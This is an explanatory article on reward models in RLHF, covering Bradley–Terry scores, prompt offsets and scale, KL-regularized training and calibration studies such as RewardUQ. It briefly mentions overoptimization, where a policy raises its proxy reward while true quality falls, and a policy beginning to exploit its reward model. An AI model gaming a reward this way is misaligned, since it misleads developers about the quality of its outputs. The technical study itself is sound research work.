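# What reward model scores mean: calibration, scale and the prediction of policy quality

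## What a reward model's score does and does not determine

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to reflect the response's quality. Developers use reward models in place of human judges because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. The language model that writes the responses is called the *policy*. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it.

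The comparisons are usually choices between two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the output of many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. A training pair built from this exchange contains the question, the two answers and the choice, but no score for either answer and no information on whether GPT-4's answer is better than an answer to a different question, such as one about cooking.

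A reward model fitted to such pairs still gives every response a number, such as 2.0, that looks like a grade. How much of that number comes from the data and how much is an arbitrary result of training depends on the formula that links scores to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, starts from strengths: item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

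$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two scores is the *margin*. A margin of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the margin grows.

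To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimize the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the training pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and about 0.69 when the scores tie. When the order is badly wrong, it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the error. The usual summary of the result is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score.

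*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions about annotators under which the Bradley–Terry formula holds. It assumes that every response has a fixed true utility, and that each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model, which has the normal cumulative distribution in place of $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation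 to a complex feedback process. The choice of formula matters little for the order of the scores, since both formulas favour the response with the higher utility, but it matters more for interpreting their size.

### A free constant for every prompt

Take any function $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to the score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, and therefore

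$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + C(x) - r(x,y_r) - C(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Adding a *prompt offset* $C(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ does not change the margins between those responses, their ranking, the predicted preference probabilities or the loss. The model would fit the data equally well if $C(x)$ were $+10$ for medical questions and $-3$ for requests for poems. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove the same invariance in *Direct Preference Optimization* for data in which people rank more than two responses. Even infinitely many comparisons between responses to the same prompt would not determine $C(x)$.

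A trained network still outputs a definite offset for each prompt. Its initial weights, its architecture and the way it generalizes between prompts all affect that offset. The offset may correlate with something useful, such as how well the policy tends to answer that kind of question, but the loss does not reward this correlation.

Some developers fix the offset by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that normalized scores to average zero on every prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. Either convention removes the ambiguity but adds no information about quality. The scores for a prompt with only terrible responses and for a prompt with only excellent ones end up centred on the same value.

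Real information about the offset has to come from other data. Labels on single responses, such as whether a text is toxic or factually correct, are one source; Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on them do not have this ambiguity. Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend this for a different reason: such responses tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should mislabel fewer pairs. They also prove that, with enough comparisons and under regularity conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. There is a separate unknown constant for each prompt unless the comparisons connect different prompts.

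### The unit of the scores

The *scale* of the scores is a different matter, because here the Bradley–Terry model does make a commitment. Solving the formula for the margin gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)},$$

so a margin is a log-odds. One unit means that the better response wins about 73% of the time, two units 88%, and three units 95%.

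If two responses to the same prompt score 2.0 and 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the predicted win probability is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$. Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, with the same margin and the same probability. Doubling the original scores gives 4.0 and 1.0, which raises the margin to 3 and the predicted probability to about 0.95. Doubling doesn't change the order of the responses, so the doubled model has the same pairwise accuracy as the original.

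The loss can be used to distinguish the original scale from the doubled one, provided that people disagree. If annotators choose the first response 82% of the time, the expected loss on this pair is about 0.475 at the original scale and 0.596 at the doubled one, because the doubled model incurs a large loss on the 18% of choices that go the other way. The two scales differ in *calibration*, which here means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so among pairs with a predicted win rate of 82%, the favourite should win about 82% of the time. Calibration can also mean that scores of single responses agree with ratings of single responses, which is a stronger demand because it requires a meaningful offset as well as a meaningful unit.

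We can read a margin as a log-odds only if the choice model is right and the fit is good.

In Sun and colleagues' account of the choice model, the randomness comes from annotators' biases, and the spread of those biases sets the unit of the reward scale. When the spread is wider, the same difference in quality produces smaller log-odds. The standard formula assumes that the spread is always the same. If annotators agree closely about arithmetic but vary widely about poetry, a margin of 1 represents a small difference in quality for arithmetic and a large one for poetry, even in a perfectly fitted model.

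The fit is the bigger practical worry. In a typical preference dataset, annotators compare each response with only one other, and only once, so each pair has a single yes-or-no label where the model needs a frequency. If the network is large enough to put every training pair in the labelled order, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further. The loss approaches zero as the margins go to infinity and has no minimum at any finite scale, so the margins at the end of training depend on when the developer stopped, the learning rate, and any regularization that limits the weights. A single wrongly ordered pair makes the best multiplier finite, but with few such pairs it can still be very large. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. This also limits the growth of the margins but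 doesn't guarantee that the resulting unit is the right one.

The labels are noisy, which makes a perfect fit less desirable. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one log-odds unit, annotators pick the better response in only about 67.5% of pairs. A network that reproduces every label in such a dataset has memorized many wrong ones, and where its margins on those pairs are wide, it scores the worse response well above the better one.

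Lopsided pairs cause a separate problem because log-odds change faster as the win probability approaches 0 or 1. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the margin by 0.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the margin by 0.70, and a probability of exactly 1 has no finite margin. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should involve responses fairly close in quality.

Because each response gets only one score, the margin between two responses also cannot distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A predicted win rate near one half may mean that annotators are evenly divided. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise and would not shrink with more data. It may also mean that the reward model has seen too few similar examples to separate the two responses. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

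Released reward models give raw scores on very different scales. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured gender bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a technician telling a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. For each of five widely used models, they took the score difference between the female and male versions, averaged it within each occupation, and then averaged the absolute values across occupations.

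| Reward model | Mean absolute margin, in the model's own units | Score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.002 | 90.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.072 | 87.6 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.293 | 95.0 |
| Skywork-8B | 1.253 | 92.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 26.975 | 83.2 |

If the Eurus figure were read as a log-odds, it would mean odds of about 500 billion to one between sentences that differ only in a pronoun. Those odds are not believable, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the figure to the model's unbounded scale. Some of the difference in margins between models could in principle be real, since a model more sensitive to pronouns would show larger margins in any unit. But Skywork-8B favours one gender in a larger share of pairs than Eurus does, and its margins are about twenty times smaller.

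ArmoRM combines predictions of 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, into one score, so its output is not a log-odds. Excluding it still leaves a roughly 375-fold difference in scale between InternLM2 and Eurus. Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe the scale of reward models as arbitrary and compare models only on measures that depend on the sign of the margin. Their description seems right for released models, but it is slightly too strong for a model trained purely on the Bradley–Terry loss, which favours one scale whenever the data contain disagreement. Ordinary training, however, gives little assurance of reaching that scale.

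### What reaches the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which does not change the policy. A developer draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This choice depends only on the order of the scores within that prompt, so the offset and scale of the scores do not affect it.

RLHF proper changes the policy's weights, and the developer has to decide how far to let it move. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence* from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

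$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy would rarely have produced. (The measure applies to best-of-n too: Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 1.8 for $n = 16$.) Policy training then maximizes

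$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts, where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. The score being optimized is only a *proxy reward*. Researchers often keep a better score, the *gold reward*, out of training and use it to represent true quality. *Overoptimization* occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

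The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form, and Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation. For a single prompt, put both terms under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

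The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So divide it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective becomes $-\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The optimum is therefore $\pi = \pi^*$, which is the starting policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$.

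Adding $C(x)$ to the scores does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies both $Z(x)$ and every weight for that prompt by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, and the two factors cancel. Multiplying the scores by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, because both replace $r/\beta$ with $cr/\beta$.

In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the worse by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. Doubling the scores raises the factor to $e^3 \approx 20$, as does halving $\beta$ instead. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the original margin of 1.5 gives a factor of about 3.3 million. A developer who switches to a reward model whose scores are ten times larger and keeps $\beta$ fixed has in effect cut the penalty to a tenth.

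Rafailov and colleagues use the cancellation to train a policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset and drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities, which direct preference optimization minimizes. The quantity $\log Z(x)$ is large when the starting policy often gives high-scoring responses to a prompt, so it roughly measures how well that policy handles the prompt overall. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine it.

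All this applies to the exact optimum. Real training takes a finite number of noisy steps, and a large offset can add to the noise unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Some algorithms standardize scores within a group of responses to the same prompt, which removes both offset and scale. Scale also affects *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over one policy's responses to one prompt. Doubling the scores quadruples this variance, and adding an offset leaves it unchanged.

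### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that many users of reward models need the score only to find good responses, and that for this it is enough to know the true reward up to a monotone transformation, meaning any change that preserves order. They compare reward models to image classifiers and other neural networks that are overconfident but widely used because their top choice is usually right. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss is meant to produce calibrated probabilities as well as the correct order, which they call a potentially harder problem. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict, for each response separately, whether it won or lost its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. They tested the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and report that the classifier is a workable substitute.

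The argument is correct for best-of-n, but its scope is limited in two ways. First, Sun and colleagues' formal condition requires the learned score to order any two prompt–response pairs as the true score does, even when the prompts differ. A reward model trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt can rank every set of candidates perfectly and still fail this condition, because its scores can include a different offset for each prompt. Second, their claim covers optimization by sampling and similar settings, whereas the KL-regularized optimum depends on the size of the margins between scores.

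Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example of how much the size of a score difference can matter in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. One response beats a reference answer 99% of the time, and another beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses. Yet their log-odds differ by about 2.3, so with $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues add that a learned reward model probably cannot distinguish two such responses reliably, in which case the tenfold shift reflects noise.

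Selection across prompts fails in a different way. Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which a developer generates several responses to each of many prompts, keeps the ones with the highest scores and fine-tunes the policy on them. The developer can keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's example there are five prompts with four responses each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
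|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The top five responses overall include two for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5. Adding 0.3 to every score for prompt 5 does not change the Bradley–Terry loss or the best response to each prompt. But the top five now include two responses for prompt 5, only one for prompt 3, and none for prompt 1. Such shifts also change which responses pass a fixed threshold, such as "keep anything above 0.65", and the threshold's effect depends on the unit of the scores as well.

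Combining several reward models raises both problems. An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task whose scores a developer merges, often in the hope that disagreement between them will reveal epistemic uncertainty. Suppose model A scores two responses 2 and 1, and model B scores them 0 and 1.5. The second response has both the higher average and the higher minimum. Adding 10 to both of B's scores raises the two averages equally, so the second response still has the higher average, but the first now has the higher minimum. Multiplying A's original scores by 3 instead gives the first response the higher average, because the difference between A's scores now has more weight. Neither change alters how either model ranks the two responses.

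In the table, "scale" means a single multiplier applied to all of a model's scores. If the multiplier varies from prompt to prompt, the result of filtering a pool also depends on it.

| Use of the scores | Does the prompt offset matter? | Does the scale matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, or keeping the best response to each prompt | No | No |
| Reading a margin as a win probability | No | Yes |
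| KL-regularized policy training | No, at the optimum | Yes; multiplying scores by $c$ equals dividing $\beta$ by $c$ |
| Filtering a pool of many prompts for the highest scores overall | Yes | No |
| Accepting responses above a fixed score | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting responses that beat a reference answer to the same prompt by a fixed margin | No | Yes, unless the required margin is zero |
| Averaging several models to rank responses to one prompt | No | Yes; the models' relative scales act as weights |
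| Taking the minimum or median of several models | Yes | Yes |

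## Predicted and observed win rates: calibration tests up to RewardUQ

Given labelled pairs and a reward model's scores for them, it is easy to check whether responses with a predicted win rate of 80% win about 80% of the time.

### Bins, diagrams and the expected calibration error

Because each pair usually has only one yes-or-no label, the check has to pool many pairs with similar predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure for classifiers, and it carries over to preferences. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins. For each bin $B_m$, compute the average predicted probability, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the frequency with which the predicted event happened, $\text{freq}(B_m)$. A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency against the prediction, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The *expected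 calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 labelled pairs, and its predictions for the favourite (the response with the higher score) take only three values:

| Predicted win rate | Pairs | Favourite's wins | Observed win rate | Gap | Prediction after rescaling | Gap after rescaling |
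|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 232 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.559 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 288 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.027 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 164 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.850 | 0.030 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.08 + 0.2 \times 0.13 = 0.066$. The model is overconfident in every bin, and its pairwise accuracy is 68.4%. (The last two columns belong to the temperature fit below.)

A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that gives every response the same score predicts a 50% chance that the first response in each pair wins. If the order within pairs is random, the first response does win half the time, so the model has an ECE of zero but cannot rank anything.

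The order also matters because preference datasets usually store the chosen response first. If an evaluation uses the predicted probability that the first response wins, every outcome it compares with that prediction is a win. In the middle row of the table, 288 pairs would then have a prediction of 0.80 and 112 a prediction of 0.20, but the observed frequency would be 100% in both bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model would fail the test. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) avoids the problem by entering every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite outcomes. The middle row becomes 400 predictions of 0.80 with an observed frequency of 0.72, and 400 predictions of 0.20 with an observed frequency of 0.28. This gives the same ECE as looking only at favourites, but the diagram now covers the range from 0 to 1 and is symmetric about its midpoint. Overconfidence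 appears as a curve flatter than the diagonal, and underconfidence as a steeper, S-shaped one.

Shen and colleagues also found that calibration can improve when the training labels get noisier. They flipped a random 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons. Reward models built on four language models kept 93% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and the reported ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Flipping labels pulls predictions towards 50%, because a response that would have won every comparison now wins only 70% of them. That would worsen the calibration of a model with correct margins, so the improvement suggests that the original margins were much too wide.

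### Fitting one temperature

Guo and colleagues observed the same overconfidence in image classifiers, whose confidence can keep growing during training just as Bradley–Terry margins can. The remedy they recommend is *temperature scaling*. The developer freezes the network, divides its output by a single number $T$, and chooses $T$ to minimize the log loss on held-out data. For a reward model the new prediction is

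$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 moves the predicted probabilities toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling, which fits $\sigma(az + b)$ to a classifier's output $z$, with $b = 0$. Preferences require $b = 0$ anyway, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability $p$ into $1 - p$.

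In the example, the best temperature is about 1.7, and the ECE drops from 0.066 to 0.025. No margin changes sign, so the accuracy remains 68.4%. The model is now slightly underconfident on close pairs and still overconfident on lopsided ones. A single temperature can't correct both errors because it scales every margin by the same factor.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) reports results for a good model and a bad one, both of which choose between candidate programs for agents that do machine-learning work. The good model, ForeCritic, had an ECE of 0.025, which a fitted temperature lowered to 0.016 without changing any decision. The bad one, Kev-9B, had an average confidence of 0.89 but was right only 54.5% of the time. Its ECE of 0.345 exactly equals that gap, so it was overconfident at more or less every confidence level. Temperature scaling corrected the ECE but left accuracy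 barely above chance. It also could not give Kev-9B ForeCritic's ability to tell easy pairs from hard ones. Kev-9B was right on only 63.5% of its most confident 22.7% of decisions, whereas ForeCritic was right on 95.2% of the 38.3% of pairs where its confidence exceeded 0.9.

Temperature scaling also does not remove the prompt offset, so uses that depend on a single response's score, such as safety gating, need a further calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

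In policy training, rescaling the scores is equivalent to changing $\beta$, so a developer who tunes $\beta$ by experiment can reach the same optimal policies with or without the fitted temperature. Calibration errors that vary between prompts, or between low and high scores, are more serious because no single $\beta$ can correct them.

### Anthropic's calibration curves

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early and influential test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They plotted the accuracy of their preference models (their name for reward models) against the margin $\Delta$, next to the curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ that a calibrated model should follow. They judged the models trained only on helpfulness comparisons to be "very well calibrated", while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data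 were slightly underconfident. The team typically trained for only one pass through the data, which limited how much the margins could inflate.

They cared about calibration because they used the score directly as the reward in policy training, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. They argued that well-calibrated scores encode the probability that people will prefer a response, "at least on-distribution with the training set". If a policy robustly reached a certain score, people like the annotators should then prefer it to a reference model at a predictable rate, provided that the scores stayed within the range the calibration study covered.

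One of the Anthropic researchers' test cases shows that preference models can be confidently wrong outside their training distribution. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The test counts the honest answer as better, but the preference models strongly favoured the fluent one. The researchers had written the fluent answer by hand, and the models had trained only on machine-generated responses.

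### The RewardBench 2 leaderboard

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider set of models, covering all the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. This benchmark offers four responses per prompt and marks one as correct. The study left out the "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct.

They tested calibration on sets of four candidates rather than on pairs. The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four candidates is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the probability that response $i$ comes first is its strength divided by the sum of the four strengths. If strength is $e^{r}$, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the prompt offset cancels here too. The formula in their appendix divides the reward scores themselves, which gives sensible probabilities only if "score" there means the exponentiated output,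 because raw scores can be negative and their ratios depend on the offset. They pooled the predictions for all four positions into ten bins and computed the ECE. They also prove that calibration on sub-rankings, such as pairs, and calibration on the top places don't in general imply each other, so these results can't be compared directly with a pairwise ECE.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, and calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, while in mathematics a small mistake can ruin an answer that otherwise looks good.

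Some correlation between accuracy and calibration was to be expected. If most models are about equally confident and their confidence generally exceeds their accuracy, a more accurate model will have a smaller gap between the two. Comparing models with equal accuracy would show whether calibration provides information beyond accuracy. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on language model training to future work.

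### RewardUQ: bounds on rewards and on preferences

All the tests so far concern a single predicted probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, deals with reward models that also estimate how far off their scores might be. Developers want these estimates so they can choose which comparisons to label next, or penalize responses with uncertain scores during policy training. Most earlier work picked one method and went straight to an application, so *RewardUQ* compares the methods.

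Each model in the comparison returns a score $r(x,y)$ and an uncertainty $u(x,y)$, which together give an interval from $\underline{r} = r - \kappa u$ to $\overline{r} = r + \kappa u$ for a chosen multiplier $\kappa$. The bounds on the preference probability combine the most and least favourable ends:

$$\overline{p}(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\overline{r}(x,y_1) - \underline{r}(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \underline{p}(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\underline{r}(x,y_1) - \overline{r}(x,y_2)\big).$$

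If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.2 and $\kappa = 2$, their intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.1 to 0.9. The predicted win rate is 0.82, with a lower bound of $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and an upper bound of $\sigma(2.5) \approx 0.92$. *RewardUQ* classifies the prediction as confident because the intervals don't overlap. If the second uncertainty were 0.6, the second interval would reach 1.7 and overlap the first, the lower bound would fall to 0.43, and the prediction would be classified as unconfident.

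To test the bounds, the team defines an expected bound calibration error (EBCE), which counts only violations:

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\underline{p}(B_m) - \text{freq}(B_m),\, 0\big).$$

Here the bins group pairs by their lower bounds. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.62 and the response wins 58% of the time, the bin contributes a gap of 0.04. A win rate of 70% would contribute nothing, because it is above the average bound. Upper bounds don't need a separate figure, because swapping the two responses in a pair turns an upper bound into a lower bound. The measure doesn't penalize wide bounds, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score zero, the best possible result.

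The *ranking score* is there to penalize that kind of evasion. Let $N_+$ and $N_-$ be the numbers of correctly and wrongly ordered pairs, and $C_+$ and $C_-$ the numbers of confident predictions among them. Then

$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{C_+}{N_+ + \alpha N_-} - \frac{C_-}{N_- + \alpha N_+}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so the model's accuracy does not affect it directly. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, divided by the total number of pairs, so accuracy has a large effect. The team uses $\alpha = 0.2$. If a model orders 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 480 of them confidently, and is confident on 40 of its 200 errors, it scores $480/840 - 40/360 \approx 0.46$.

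### Four ways to estimate the uncertainty

The ensemble that needs the least compute in the study keeps one language model frozen and trains 20 small networks, or heads, on its internal representation of the response. The score is the average of their outputs and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. A penalty keeps each head close to its random starting point, so that the heads' outputs still differ where the data provide little information. A second penalty, which Eisenstein and colleagues also used, centres the scores of each pair on zero. The Zurich team calls this step crucial. Without it, each head could learn a different offset for the same prompt, and those differences would increase the measured uncertainty even though they don't affect any preference.

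The second method is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to a network's layers, so each member can change how the language model represents the text without being a full copy of the model.

The third uses the implicit reward in the probabilities of a policy trained with direct preference optimization. To get a spread of values, it applies dropout with 20 random masks, each of which switches off part of the final representation.

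The last is a Bayesian linear head. The score is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the frozen representation, and the method approximates the plausible values of $\theta$ with a normal distribution around the best fit. The uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

with the sum running over training pairs of a preferred response $z^+$ and a rejected one $z^-$. It is large when $z$ points in a direction in which the training pairs seldom differed. The offset problem returns here in a new form. A feature that depends only on the prompt is identical in $z^+$ and $z^-$ and cancels from $H$, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. That uncertainty widens the interval for each response, although it has no bearing on which response is better.

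### What the Zurich team found

The team tuned each method on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 for validation. It chose the settings with the best ranking score among those with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on validation data, then ran the final test on RewardBench. It repeated the training on two other preference datasets, Skywork with about 77,000 pairs and Tulu 3 with about 273,000. Training started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on some 26 million preference pairs. The team ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required.

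All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01 on the two models analysed in detail, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Across the wider set of runs, the ECE mostly stayed below 0.1 and the EBCE below 0.04, but the EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

An ECE just under 0.1 is fairly loose, since it allows every prediction to be off by almost 10 percentage points, so that predictions of 80% come true just over 70% of the time. The smaller model's predictions also clustered around 50%, where a low ECE is easy to achieve, and its rarer high-confidence predictions were somewhat overconfident.

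No method in RewardUQ was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback. Model size and initialization made the most difference. The two methods with a frozen language model gained a lot from starting with a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, which can adjust the representation. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models got larger, which RewardUQ attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

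The comparison between methods deserves some caution because the multiplier $\kappa$ was 2 for the small heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A smaller multiplier makes more predictions count as confident, so the ranking score depends partly on this choice. The advantage of good initialization seems more reliable because it also appears in plain accuracy.

RewardUQ did not train a policy with any of these models, which is its most important limit and one the paper acknowledges. The aim was to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other things that affect a training run. That is a sensible way to compare estimators, but a developer cannot learn from the results whether the model with the best ranking score would produce a better policy, or whether its bounds would widen when a policy begins to exploit it.

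### Divided annotators and missing data

The bounds in *RewardUQ* are meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data. The win probability already accounts for aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement among annotators. A prediction of 50% with bounds of 48% and 52% therefore indicates that people are evenly split on the pair, while bounds of 10% and 90% around the same prediction indicate that there was too little data to estimate the split.

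The variance of the label separates the two kinds. Let each member of an ensemble predict a win probability $p$:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

If two ensemble members both predict 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. Both ensembles have a total of 0.25 and an average prediction of 0.5, so they look the same in a reliability diagram of averaged predictions.

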